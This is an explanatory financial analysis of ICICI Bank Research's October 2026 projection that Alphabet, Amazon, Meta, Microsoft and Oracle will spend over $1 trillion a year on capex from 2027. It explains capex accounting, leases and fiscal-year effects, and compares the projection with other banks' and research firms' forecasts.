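# ICICI Bank Research's October 2026 projection that hyperscaler capex will exceed $1 trillion a year from 2027

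## What is hyperscaler capex, and how is it counted?

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers, which are buildings full of servers used for cloud computing and artificial intelligence. Financial analysts often use the word for five American companies: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as data centers and servers. In October 2026 ICICI Bank Research, the research arm of an Indian bank, projected that the five companies' capex would exceed $1 trillion a year from 2027.

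In 2025 the same five companies spent about $416 billion by one count and nearly $500 billion by another. Both totals are correct, but they use different accounting rules, so a forecast means little unless the reader knows which rules it uses.

### Why the five companies build

Most of the five build data centers both to rent computing to customers and to run their own products. Alphabet uses its infrastructure for Search and YouTube and also sells capacity through Google Cloud. Amazon puts most of its technology spending into its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), though its online store runs on the same kind of equipment. Microsoft says it is spending mainly because of growth in its cloud services and AI training, the computing work that produces a new model. Oracle focuses the most on renting out computing. In its June 2026 results, Oracle (2026) attributed its growth to demand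 for cloud infrastructure to train and run AI.

Meta is the exception because it builds computing capacity for its own use. Advertising brought in $196 billion of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for 2025, and the company had no cloud business. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, noted press reports in July 2026 that Meta planned to sell spare computing capacity, but Meta had not confirmed the plan.

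When a company rents out a server, it can measure the return by what the customer pays, but when it uses the server itself, it has to look for the return in ad or retail sales. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave indirect evidence of such a return in an earnings call covered by S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). He said that shoppers who use the company's AI assistant are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The assistant may be increasing sales, but people who are about to buy something may also be more likely to use it.

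### One server purchase through the accounts

Suppose a company pays $3 million for a rack of AI servers. The rack will work for six years and bring in $1.2 million a year after electricity and other running costs. (These are invented round numbers, and they ignore tax.)

When the company pays, its cash falls by $3 million and its capex rises by $3 million. Its profit does not change, because it has exchanged cash for an asset with the same recorded value. The cost reduces profit later through depreciation, the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. Over a six-year life, the charge is $500,000 a year. No cash leaves the company when it books the charge, because it has already paid for the asset.

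Free cash flow, by contrast, falls by the full amount of capex immediately. It equals the cash a company's business brings in (operating cash flow) minus capex.

| $ million | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Capex | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−1.8** | **1.2** | **4.2** |
| Depreciation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
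| **Profit** | **0.7** | **0.7** | **4.2** |

Profit and free cash flow add up to the same total over the life of the rack, but in any single year one can be positive while the other is negative. A company that buys more servers every year always has a large part of its fleet in year 1. Oracle is the clearest real example. For the year to May 2026, Oracle (2026) reported a net profit of $17.1 billion. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash and it spent $55.7 billion on capex, so its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion.

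Alphabet also starts charging depreciation only when an asset is ready for use, which can be months or years after the company buys the land or equipment. It spent $91.4 billion on capex in 2025 and charged $21.1 billion of depreciation, some of it on equipment from earlier years, so most of the cost of the 2025 purchases had not yet reduced its profit.

Each company estimates the useful life of its own equipment, and investors argue about those estimates. According to FactSet, the hyperscalers assume five to six years for computing equipment, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry think three or four is more accurate. If the rack above were depreciated over three years instead of six, depreciation would double to $1 million a year and profit in each of those years would fall from $700,000 to $200,000, but capex would stay at $3 million. The assumed lifetime therefore affects reported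 profit but not past capex. How long the equipment actually lasts does affect future capex, because equipment that wears out sooner needs replacing sooner.

### Leases

The largest differences between counts come from leases. Hyperscalers rent many of their data centers under two kinds of lease. A finance lease is a long lease that the company records much like a purchase made with borrowed money, as an asset and a debt. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and the company records its cost as a yearly expense.

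Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared how the companies treat finance leases when they announce their capex. For a ten-year finance lease worth $10 billion, Microsoft would count the full amount when the lease begins. Meta would count only the principal it repays, on average $1 billion a year. Alphabet and Oracle would count nothing, because they report only cash purchases. None of the four would count an operating lease of the same size.

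Companies treat finance leases differently in their filings. Meta's 2025 capex of $72.2 billion consists of $69.7 billion of purchases and $2.5 billion of principal payments on finance leases. Oracle subtracts only cash purchases in its free cash flow table. Amazon reports "cash capital expenditures" and separately lists the property it acquired under finance leases, which totaled $2.9 billion in 2025.

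| Company | Fiscal year ends | What its announced capex includes | Last two full years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December | Cash purchases | $52.5bn, $91.4bn |
| Amazon | December | Cash purchases (basis used in its annual report) | $77.7bn, $128.3bn |
| Meta | December | Cash purchases and finance-lease principal repaid | $39.2bn, $72.2bn |
| Microsoft | June | Cash purchases, new finance leases, and equipment received but not yet paid for | $64.6bn, $115.9bn (cash purchases only) |
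| Oracle | May | Cash purchases | $21.2bn, $55.7bn |

Outside analysts can count capex in other ways. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a cloud-industry blog post, puts Meta's 2025 capex at 44% of its revenue, while Meta's own total comes to 36%. Counting new finance leases in full, instead of the yearly repayments, would probably explain most of the gap.

In July 2026, an accounting change cut Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. The company lengthened the assumed life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, CFO Dive reported. Under one test in US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the change can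 make it an operating lease, which is not counted in capex. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

No version of capex includes leases that have not yet begun. Fortune (2026) reported that Moody's Ratings, a credit-rating agency, found the five companies had signed $662 billion of such leases by the end of 2025, mostly for data centers. When those buildings open, only some of the leases will enter capex, as finance leases.

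### Cash, calendars and warehouses

Delivery and payment can fall in different quarters. If servers arrive in June and Microsoft pays for them in August, its announced capex rises in the June quarter and its cash purchases rise in the next one. Some spending is also recorded outside the line for property and equipment. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's cash spending on "other investing" rose by $22.2 billion, primarily to help with the purchase of components.

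Some Oracle customers pay for the chips it uses, which further complicates the count. They either give Oracle the money in advance or buy the chips themselves and supply them. By June 2026, such arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. Customer-supplied chips add nothing to Oracle's cash capex, although they do the same work in the same buildings as chips Oracle bought.

Annual totals also depend on whether they use fiscal or calendar years. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so analysts can easily regroup its quarters into calendar years. Oracle's ends in May, so its quarters don't line up with calendar quarters, and Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. The choice of year matters little when spending is level, but Oracle's capex rose from $21.2 billion in the year to May 2025 to $55.7 billion in the following year, and calendar 2025 includes parts of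 both.

Finally, capex includes things that have little to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and its delivery network, and Alphabet's includes offices. Epoch AI notes that company statements support the view that AI is driving the growth, but the filings do not give AI's exact share. The nearest substitute is FactSet's breakdown of data center spending, in which processors and servers make up about 60% of the total in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. This is only a rough measure of AI spending, because many servers do ordinary cloud work such as hosting websites and databases.

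### Guidance, forecasts and consensus

Past capex is at least a matter of record. Figures for the future come from people with different knowledge and different motives.

Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend or earn. In January 2026 Meta told investors to expect capex of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, including principal payments on finance leases. A company can revise its guidance at any time, and Meta later raised that range to between $125 billion and $145 billion. An analyst's forecast is the estimate of one person or firm. It can cover many years ahead and use whatever counting rule the analyst prefers. Consensus is the average of financial analysts' published estimates, which data companies such as Bloomberg collect.

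Averaging analysts' estimates reduces individual errors but not an error that most analysts share. In February 2026 Alphabet said it would spend as much as $185 billion during the year. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). After surprises like this, analysts move their estimates toward the company's number, and FactSet describes repeated upward revisions in line with guidance. Agreement between consensus and guidance for the current year is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because analysts largely base their estimates on the guidance. For distant years there is usually no guidance, and consensus is the average of forecasts from whichever analysts have published that far ahead.

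Microsoft's guidance runs above analysts' estimates partly because the guidance includes finance leases, according to FactSet. A reader comparing the two could mistake an accounting difference for a disagreement about how much Microsoft will build.

### What the companies spent from 2020 to 2025

The asset manager Vanguard gives a convenient series for all five companies in a chart, Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

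| Year | Five-company capex | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97bn | |
| 2021 | $131bn | +35% |
| 2022 | $159bn | +21% |
| 2023 | $154bn | −3% |
| 2024 | $241bn | +56% |
| 2025 | $416bn | +73% |

The chart accompanies an article in *Economics and markets* by Baynes (2026), a Vanguard strategist. Baynes takes the data from Bloomberg and does not define capex. The size of the figures suggests that they cover cash spending in calendar years and exclude new finance leases.

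Hyperscaler capex more than quadrupled in five years, with about four-fifths of the increase coming after 2023. Epoch AI finds that it grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Starting in 2023 makes growth look slightly faster, because spending fell slightly that year.

Totals for 2025 vary with the counting method. The cash figures that the five companies reported for their own fiscal 2025 add up to about $375 billion, which is lower than Vanguard's total mainly because Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years closed before the heavy spending of the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gets nearly $500 billion by adding new finance leases to cash purchases and aligning the companies' fiscal quarters. Epoch had to infer Meta's and Oracle's new leases from changes in their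 lease balances, and it warns that this method may miss some. It also excludes operating leases, so its total still understates the capacity that the companies took on.

The growth a forecast implies depends on which total it is compared with. A projection of $750 billion for 2026 would be double the fiscal-year cash total and about 50% more than Epoch's total.

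## What did the ICICI report project, and where might its figures come from?

ICICI Bank Research expects the five hyperscalers to spend $729 billion on capex in 2026, $1.069 trillion in 2027, and more than $1 trillion in each later year through 2030. The figures appear in a report about the bond market, as part of its explanation of why interest rates were rising. The bank's economists probably took them from estimates that other analysts had already published.

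### A report about bonds

The Indian news agency ANI described the report on October 7 in a story that Times of Oman published as *Global bond sell-off likely to continue near term* (2026). ICICI Bank wanted to explain why investors around the world were selling government bonds. When bond prices fall, yields, the returns buyers earn by holding the bonds, go up. The yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond had reached 5.3%, its highest since 2002. The bank expected yields to keep rising and perhaps to peak in early 2027.

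The bank mainly blamed government deficits and debt, but it also pointed to AI. By its count, American hyperscalers had already borrowed $220 billion in 2026, and AI-related companies could sell about $500 billion of bonds in 2027. The bank compared that with $400 billion to $500 billion of long-term US Treasury bonds. If companies and governments compete for the same long-term savings, governments may have to offer higher yields. The bank called this "reverse crowding out" because economists more often worry that government borrowing will crowd out private investment.

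In this argument, capex indicates how much money the AI companies need. ICICI Bank also thought AI borrowing could peak in 2027, because earlier investments would begin to earn money and the companies could pay for more of their capex from operating cash flow.

ANI's story omits the report's title, its authors and the source of its capex figures. It refers to "US hyperscalers" without naming them. Its capex figures stop at 2027, so the amounts for 2028, 2029 and 2030 are unknown, except that the bank expects each to exceed $1 trillion. The story also leaves unclear whether the totals include finance leases and whether they follow fiscal or calendar years.

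Two other ICICI publications are easy to confuse with this one. One is about data centers in India and comes from ICICI Securities, a separate company in the same group, covered in The Tribune's *India emerges as global data centre hub amid capacity crunch*. The other is ICICI Bank's forecast that the US government could reach its $41.1 trillion debt limit by mid-2027, covered in EconoTimes' *ICICI Bank Forecast Says U.S. Could Reach $41.1 Trillion Debt Limit* (2026).

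### How well the bond argument holds up

Other counts of hyperscaler borrowing are in the same range as ICICI Bank's $220 billion. AMRO, an organization that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, found that the five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar debt in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). ICICI Bank's figure may be higher because it includes loans, bonds in other currencies or more companies. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, gave a closer figure of $223 billion for 2026 bond sales by major US technology companies, which Free Press Journal reported in September in *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*.

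The comparison with Treasury bonds is less secure. AMRO counted $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasury securities sold in those nine months, a rate of more than $1 trillion a year. ICICI Bank's figure of $400 billion to $500 billion must use a narrower definition, which may leave out ten-year bonds or subtract the old bonds that the government repays. $500 billion of AI bonds would equal about half of the long-term Treasury supply on AMRO's count, but would match or exceed all of it on ICICI Bank's.

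AMRO's economists also tested whether hyperscaler bonds move government yields, using 14 bond issues between January 2023 and October 2026. On the days the companies announced them, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by an average of 0.038 percentage points more than on other days. This supports ICICI Bank's claim about the direction of the effect, but the size is small. Even if all 14 increases had been permanent, they would add up to about half a percentage point. The economists cautioned that their method may understate the effect because investors often anticipate large deals.

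The bank's forecast that yields will peak in early 2027 also deserves some caution. In early March 2026, ICICI Bank's Economic Research Desk expected the US Federal Reserve to cut interest rates by half a percentage point over the year. The Fed instead raised rates by a quarter of a point in September.

### What the capex figures imply

A rise from $729 billion to $1.069 trillion is an increase of $340 billion, or about 47%, in one year. That increase is about 90% of what the five companies reported spending in fiscal 2025.

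Capex of $729 billion in 2026 would be 75% more than Vanguard's total for 2025 and about 46% more than Epoch AI's. Using Vanguard's total, growth would slow from 75% in 2026 to 47% in 2027, although the yearly increase would rise slightly, from $313 billion to $340 billion.

The projection implies at least $4.07 trillion of capex from 2027 to 2030, with $1.069 trillion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in each of the next three years. Adding 2026 brings the five-year total to at least $4.8 trillion. *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI providers, a wider group than the hyperscalers, to spend $6 trillion on infrastructure from 2027 to 2030.

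"Above $1 trillion a year" is only a minimum, so it doesn't show whether ICICI Bank expects spending to shrink, level off or keep growing after 2027. Capex could fall by 6% after 2027, stay at that level until 2030 and still satisfy the projection. It could also grow by 10% a year to $1.42 trillion in 2030, for a four-year total of almost $5 trillion.

### Where the figures might come from

The bank's economists probably did not build their own forecast of hyperscaler capex, given their usual work. ICICI Bank describes the team as an in-house group that writes about economies and financial markets for clients. Its listed subjects include growth, inflation, government budgets, trade, currencies, commodities and bonds. Analysts who follow the shares of companies like Amazon and Oracle normally forecast those companies' capex.

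The team also uses outside data in its other reports. ICICI Bank's *Monthly Economy Overview Dec2025* (2026), for example, credits a table of Indian inflation figures to the data company CEIC, a government press release and "ICICI Bank Research". If the economists handled hyperscaler capex the same way, they took the numbers from a data provider or another bank and arranged them for their own report.

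The consensus part of the Vanguard chart and a Bank of America forecast, both from the summer of 2026, look much like ICICI Bank's figures. The Bank of America forecast is available only second-hand, through Longport's *BofA* (2026), a July 31 summary on an investor forum. The summary covers the same five companies.

| Year | ICICI Bank | Vanguard (consensus) | Bank of America, as summarized on Longport |
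|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $729bn | $777bn | $730bn |
| 2027 | $1,069bn | about $1.1tn | over $1tn |
| 2028 | over $1tn | about $1.2tn | over $1tn |
| 2029 | over $1tn | about $1.1tn | not given |
| 2030 | over $1tn | about $1.2tn | not given |

ICICI Bank's 2026 figure matches Bank of America's almost exactly, since $729 billion rounds to $730 billion. Its 2027 figure matches Vanguard's as closely as a rounded chart allows, and both series run to 2030. The precision of $1.069 trillion also weakly suggests that it is a sum of average estimates for five companies, since an economist making a rough judgment would be more likely to write $1.1 trillion.

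The $48 billion gap between ICICI Bank's and Vanguard's figures for 2026 makes it less likely that they used the same source. Analysts raised their estimates during 2026, so a consensus total from October should be higher than one from August or earlier, but ICICI Bank's total is lower than Vanguard's. Microsoft's accounting change in July could explain less than a third of the gap, because it removed about $15 billion from the company's expected capex.

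The use of fiscal rather than calendar years may explain more of the $48 billion difference. According to the Longport summary, Bank of America expected capex to grow by about 100% in 2026, to $730 billion. That implies about $365 billion for 2025, which is well below Vanguard's $416 billion but close to the $375 billion that the companies reported for their own fiscal years. The choice between fiscal and calendar years changes the 2025 total by about $41 billion, and a similar effect in 2026 would account for most of the difference.

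If ICICI Bank's figure also uses fiscal years, $729 billion and $777 billion may be two counts of nearly the same spending plans. This is only a possibility, because it depends on a rounded growth rate in a second-hand summary.

The evidence suggests that ICICI Bank used consensus estimates, either directly from a data company or through another bank's research. But the economists may have adjusted the numbers, or used a single bank's forecast that happened to be close to the average. A source line under the relevant chart or table in the original report would show where the figures came from.

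The source of the figures affects how much weight the projection deserves. If ICICI Bank, Vanguard and Bank of America all copied or averaged estimates from the same group of analysts, their agreement would not make $1 trillion a year any more likely than those estimates already did.

### Why the jump ends in a plateau

In Vanguard's chart of the consensus forecast, capex rises by about $360 billion in 2026 and $320 billion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The small changes after 2027 may come from rounding, since $1.14 trillion would appear as $1.1 trillion and $1.16 trillion as $1.2 trillion, but rounding can't explain why rapid growth ends so suddenly.

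Analysts may really expect spending to level off. They could still expect AI to keep growing, because capex measures what the companies add each year. Suppose, for simplicity, that everything they buy lasts six years. On Vanguard's figures, the equipment in use would have cost about $2.8 trillion at the end of 2027 and about $5.8 trillion at the end of 2030. The companies could double their equipment in three years without increasing their yearly spending.

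A plateau also fits Bank of America's forecast, reported by Longport, that the major cloud providers' revenue would grow by 35% to 45% a year from 2026 to 2028. If capex levels off while revenue grows that fast, operating cash flow can catch up with spending. ICICI Bank's argument that borrowing could peak in 2027 relies on a similar shift, because companies can borrow less only if their operating cash flow grows by more dollars than their capex does, or if they run down their savings. Cash flow can outgrow capex much more easily when capex stays flat.

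The plateau could instead come from how consensus estimates are made. Some analysts publish no estimates beyond the period that guidance covers, and others may repeat their last figure for later years.

A shrinking group of analysts can create a plateau. For example, four analysts might estimate one company's capex for 2027, but only two of them might publish an estimate for 2028.

| Analyst | 2027 | 2028 |
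|---|---|---|
| A | $200bn | $220bn |
| B | $220bn | $242bn |
| C | $240bn | no estimate |
| D | $260bn | no estimate |
| **Consensus** | **$230bn** | **$231bn** |

Analysts A and B both expect capex to grow by 10%, but the consensus is almost flat because the two highest estimates, from C and D, have dropped out. If C and D had kept publishing instead of A and B, with the same 10% growth, the consensus would have risen by about 20%. A change in which analysts publish can therefore raise or lower the average, and it could produce some of the ups and downs in Vanguard's chart.

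Estimates for 2026 rose quickly, which makes a flat line several years ahead hard to rely on. In September 2025, Citigroup expected hyperscalers' AI capex to reach $490 billion by the end of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Citigroup forecasts Big Tech's AI spending to cross US$2.8 trillion by 2029* (2025). In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex 600 bn in 2026* (2025), a post on an engineering society's blog, put total hyperscaler capex for 2026 at about $600 billion. By the following summer, Bank of America estimated $730 billion and Vanguard's chart showed $777 billion. The forecasts aren't all directly comparable, because Citigroup counted only AI spending, but the increase from December to July alone is more than 20%.

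Forecasters were still raising their numbers in October 2026. The market research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth at nine American and Chinese companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If estimates for the next year can change this much, estimates for 2029 and 2030 are probably a poor guide to when spending will peak. A lack of long-range information therefore seems the better explanation for most of the plateau, though spending could still level off for other reasons.

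The individual estimates behind the consensus would provide a more direct test. Data companies can count how many analysts contribute to each year's average. If 30 analysts forecast Amazon's capex for 2027 and only three do so for 2030, the 2030 average reflects very few opinions. Comparing only the analysts who publish estimates for both years would show whether they expect flat spending, or whether they forecast growth and the average is flat only because the group of analysts changes. Where analysts do forecast flat spending, their written reports could show whether they have a reason, such as a shortage of electricity, or only repeated the previous year's number.

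Older consensus forecasts would offer another check on the plateau after 2027. If the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 also flattened soon after the period covered by guidance, and analysts later raised them each time, then analysts are probably repeating the same habit at a higher level of spending. If the older forecasts kept rising into their final years, the current plateau would be better evidence that analysts have changed their minds about how long the growth can last.

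## How does the projection compare with other forecasts, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

Forecasts of hyperscaler capex for 2027 range from $870 billion to more than $1.5 trillion, and ICICI Bank's $1.069 trillion is nearer the bottom of that range. The forecasts differ mostly because forecasters count different companies or published at different times. Forecasts made in late 2025 for 2026 were all too low, and the latest estimates for 2026 exceed most of them by 20% to 65%.

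### What other forecasters expect

The highest forecast comes from TrendForce, which counts four Chinese companies as well as ICICI Bank's five. In October it expected the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) forecast that the same companies would spend $887 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027.

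S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) added SpaceX to the five companies and projected more than $1.3 trillion "by 2027". The credit-rating agency must mean 2027 alone, since even ICICI Bank's figures for 2026 and 2027 add up to $1.8 trillion. ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026) reports Jefferies' July figures, which leave out Oracle. The investor website I/O Fund cites a JPMorgan forecast and a consensus for the four largest companies, both from about August.

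Few forecasters publish a figure for 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center* (2026) gives a combined total for several years.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | To 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank | October 7 | Five | $729bn | $1,069bn | Over $1tn a year |
| TrendForce, via EconoTimes | October 14 | Nine: the five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957bn | Over $1.5tn | Not given |
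| S&P Global Ratings | August 27 | Six: the five and SpaceX | Not given | Over $1.3tn | Slower growth from 2028 |
| TrendForce | August 3 | Same nine | $887bn | About $1.3tn | Not given |
| JPMorgan, via I/O Fund | About August | Unclear | $800bn | $1tn | Not given |
| Consensus, via I/O Fund | About August | Four: the five without Oracle | Not given | $935bn | Not given |
| Jefferies, via ANI | July 24 | Same four | $695bn | $870bn | Not given |
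| Goldman Sachs strategists | June 10 | Five | About $755bn (consensus) | About $1.1tn; $1.4tn at most | Not given |
| Goldman Sachs share analysts | June 2 | Same four | Not given | Not given | $5.3tn in total, 2025 to 2030 |

### Goldman Sachs's different figures

Two Goldman teams produced the figures in the table, and news stories often blur them together.

The $5.3 trillion figure comes from the analysts who follow each company's shares. The total includes 2025, although Goldman's summary describes it as spending "by 2030". Shah (2026), reporting for Reuters, adds that it covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and uses fiscal years. Those four companies reported about $360 billion of capex for fiscal 2025. Subtracting that and roughly $700 billion for 2026 leaves about $4.2 trillion for 2027 to 2030, or a little over $1 trillion a year.

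ICICI Bank's projection implies at least $4.07 trillion over the same four years, including Oracle. Goldman's analysts expected slightly more from four companies than ICICI Bank's minimum for five. Goldman's total also leaves little room for growth late in the decade. If the four companies spend about $935 billion in 2027, in line with the August consensus, they would average about $1.1 trillion a year over the next three years, close to the plateau in Vanguard's chart.

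The $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion figures come from Goldman's stock market strategists. According to a summary of their June note quoted by Økonomisk Ugebrev, a Danish business publication, they called analysts' consensus for 2027, then $920 billion, too conservative. They calculated that capex would be roughly $1.1 trillion if the extra investment reached 2% to 3% of GDP, as it did when the United States built its railroads and car industry. The $1.4 trillion figure was their "most bullish scenario", according to a news article carried by the website ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, so it is wrong to quote it as Goldman's forecast.

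The strategists appear to count the same five companies as ICICI Bank. Pluang's *Goldman Sachs forecasts hyperscaler AI data center capex to hit $1.1T* (2026), a news summary on a trading app, names the five, and AllMind AI's *Your raise used to go offshore. Then it went to a buyback* attributes Goldman's $755 billion for 2026 to the "top five hyperscalers". Neither is a strong source, but the totals are consistent with them. The June consensus was that capex would grow 84% in 2026 and 22% in 2027, reaching $920 billion. That implies about $410 billion in 2025, close to Vanguard's figure of $416 billion for the five companies that year.

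Another Goldman Sachs series resembles ICICI Bank's even more closely, but it covers AI spending across the whole industry, regardless of who pays. *Tracking Trillions* (2026) puts this capex, which includes chips, data centers and power, at $765 billion in 2026, $1.011 trillion in 2027 and $1.579 trillion in 2030. The series is useful mainly for comparing growth rates, because it keeps growing by 13% or more a year through 2030 while the company forecasts flatten.

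Two other trillion-dollar forecasts also cover more companies than the hyperscalers. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adds private and foreign companies but excludes spending unrelated to AI. The market research firm Dell'Oro expects data center capex by all companies worldwide to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

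### Is there room for Oracle?

Jefferies expected the four largest companies to spend $695 billion in 2026. Subtracting that from ICICI Bank's $729 billion leaves $34 billion for Oracle, which is implausibly little. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and, according to Pluang, expects to spend up to $95 billion in the following year. Spreading each fiscal year's spending evenly across its months gives Oracle almost $80 billion in calendar 2026.

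The companies' guidance makes the problem worse. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the four largest companies' October guidance for calendar 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, which leaves at most $9 billion for Oracle.

The numbers fit if ICICI Bank's total uses each company's fiscal year. By October, Microsoft and Oracle had reported their spending for fiscal 2026. For the other three companies, the latest guidance available when the bank published was from July.

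| Company | Fiscal 2026 ended or ends in | Capex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | December | $220.0bn | July guidance |
| Alphabet | December | $200.0bn | Midpoint of July guidance |
| Meta | December | $137.5bn | Midpoint of July guidance |
| Microsoft | June | $115.9bn | Cash spent |
| Oracle | May | $55.7bn | Cash spent |
| **Total** | | **$729.1bn** | |

The total matches ICICI Bank's figure to the nearest billion. This must be partly luck, because analysts' estimates rarely average out at the midpoint of guidance. But the calendar-year alternative, the midpoint of October guidance plus $80 billion for Oracle, is about $810 billion, which is far from the bank's figure.

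The Jefferies and ICICI Bank forecasts are therefore probably compatible. The $34 billion difference seems to come from subtracting a calendar-year total from a fiscal-year one, and we can't infer from it what either expects from Oracle.

The difference between fiscal and calendar years also affects the 2027 figure. On a fiscal basis, ICICI Bank's $1.069 trillion includes Microsoft's spending from July 2026 to June 2027 and Oracle's from June 2026 to May 2027. A calendar-year total would cover later months, so it would be higher as long as spending is rising. For 2026, the calendar total is about $80 billion higher than the fiscal one, although part of that gap comes from the finance leases in Microsoft's guidance. With a similar gap in 2027, ICICI Bank's figure would be equivalent to about $1.15 trillion for the calendar year.

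### How much the forecasters really disagree

The other forecasts can be made roughly comparable with ICICI Bank's by adding or removing companies so that they cover the same five. In August, TrendForce said the five American companies accounted for nearly 90% of its total, so the Chinese companies to remove made up a little over 10%. Jefferies' forecast leaves out Oracle, which accounts for up to $95 billion.

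Comparing the forecasts also requires adjusting for when they were published. Jefferies published after Alphabet's second-quarter results but before those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. By about August, the consensus for 2027 for the same four companies was $65 billion higher than the Jefferies figure. That difference is a reasonable guess at how much the later information raised forecasts. The difference between TrendForce's August and October forecasts measures the effect of timing directly.

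| Forecast for 2027 | Difference from ICICI Bank | Due to companies covered | Due to date | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | +$460bn | +$130bn (four Chinese companies) | +$230bn (raised since August) | +$100bn |
| S&P Global Ratings | Over +$230bn | SpaceX, amount unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jefferies | −$199bn | −$95bn (Oracle) | −$65bn | −$39bn |
| Goldman Sachs strategists | About +$30bn | None | Unknown | Within rounding |

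Jefferies's forecast is within 4% of ICICI Bank's, and Goldman's main estimate is even closer. TrendForce's August forecast for the five companies is about $1.17 trillion, which is $100 billion more than ICICI Bank's figure but only about $20 billion more than that figure converted to calendar years.

The forecasts now differ because TrendForce raised its own on October 14, a week after the ICICI story appeared. The change is too large to attribute to the Chinese companies. For the five American companies to total only $1.069 trillion, the four Chinese companies would have to spend about $460 billion in 2027, almost half of what TrendForce expects all nine to spend in 2026.

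TrendForce's October number for 2026 is also high compared with the companies' plans. If the five American companies still make up nearly 90% of it, they would spend about $860 billion, which is $50 billion more than the total of their October guidance and Oracle's likely spending. The Chinese share may have grown since August. TrendForce may also expect the companies to exceed their guidance, or it may count payments that the companies leave out. It attributes the higher outlook partly to more expensive servers and to advance payments that some suppliers want.

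S&P's forecast includes SpaceX. The company would have to spend more than $230 billion in 2027 to account for the whole difference from ICICI Bank's projection, and that is more than Amazon's guidance for 2026. S&P is therefore probably more optimistic about the other five companies as well, unless it includes leases that ICICI Bank leaves out. S&P also assumes that capex will grow more slowly from 2028. Capex would still be growing, so S&P's later figures should be well above ICICI Bank's minimum of $1 trillion a year.

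### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

The year is not over, but the latest estimates are firm enough to check older forecasts against. October guidance adds up to about $810 billion. That is close to the August consensus for American hyperscalers, which Goldman put at $794 billion, apparently for the same five companies.

A widely quoted forecast of $602 billion covered the five companies and implied growth of 36%. IEEE ComSoc credits it to the credit research firm CreditSights in November 2025, but the credit appears in an AI-generated table, so the origin is uncertain. The August consensus is 32% higher than this forecast.

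BNN Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Citigroup had just raised its forecast from $420 billion to $490 billion. That forecast counted only AI spending, so comparing it with the $794 billion total would greatly overstate its error. If AI accounts for 75% of the total, the share IEEE ComSoc gave in December 2025, AI spending comes to about $600 billion. Goldman's method, which subtracts what the companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom, gives $635 billion using Vanguard's figure for 2022. On either estimate, Citigroup's forecast was too low, but by less than most.

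| Forecast for 2026 | Made in | Forecast | Latest comparable figure | Latest is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup (AI spending only) | September 2025 | $490bn | $600bn to $635bn | 22% to 30% |
| TrendForce (growth rate) | October 2025 | +24% | +106% | About 66% |
| Figure credited to CreditSights | November 2025 | $602bn | $794bn | 32% |
| Consensus reported by Goldman Sachs | December 2025 | $527bn | $794bn | 51% |
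| Goldman Sachs upper estimate | December 2025 | About $727bn | $794bn | 9% |

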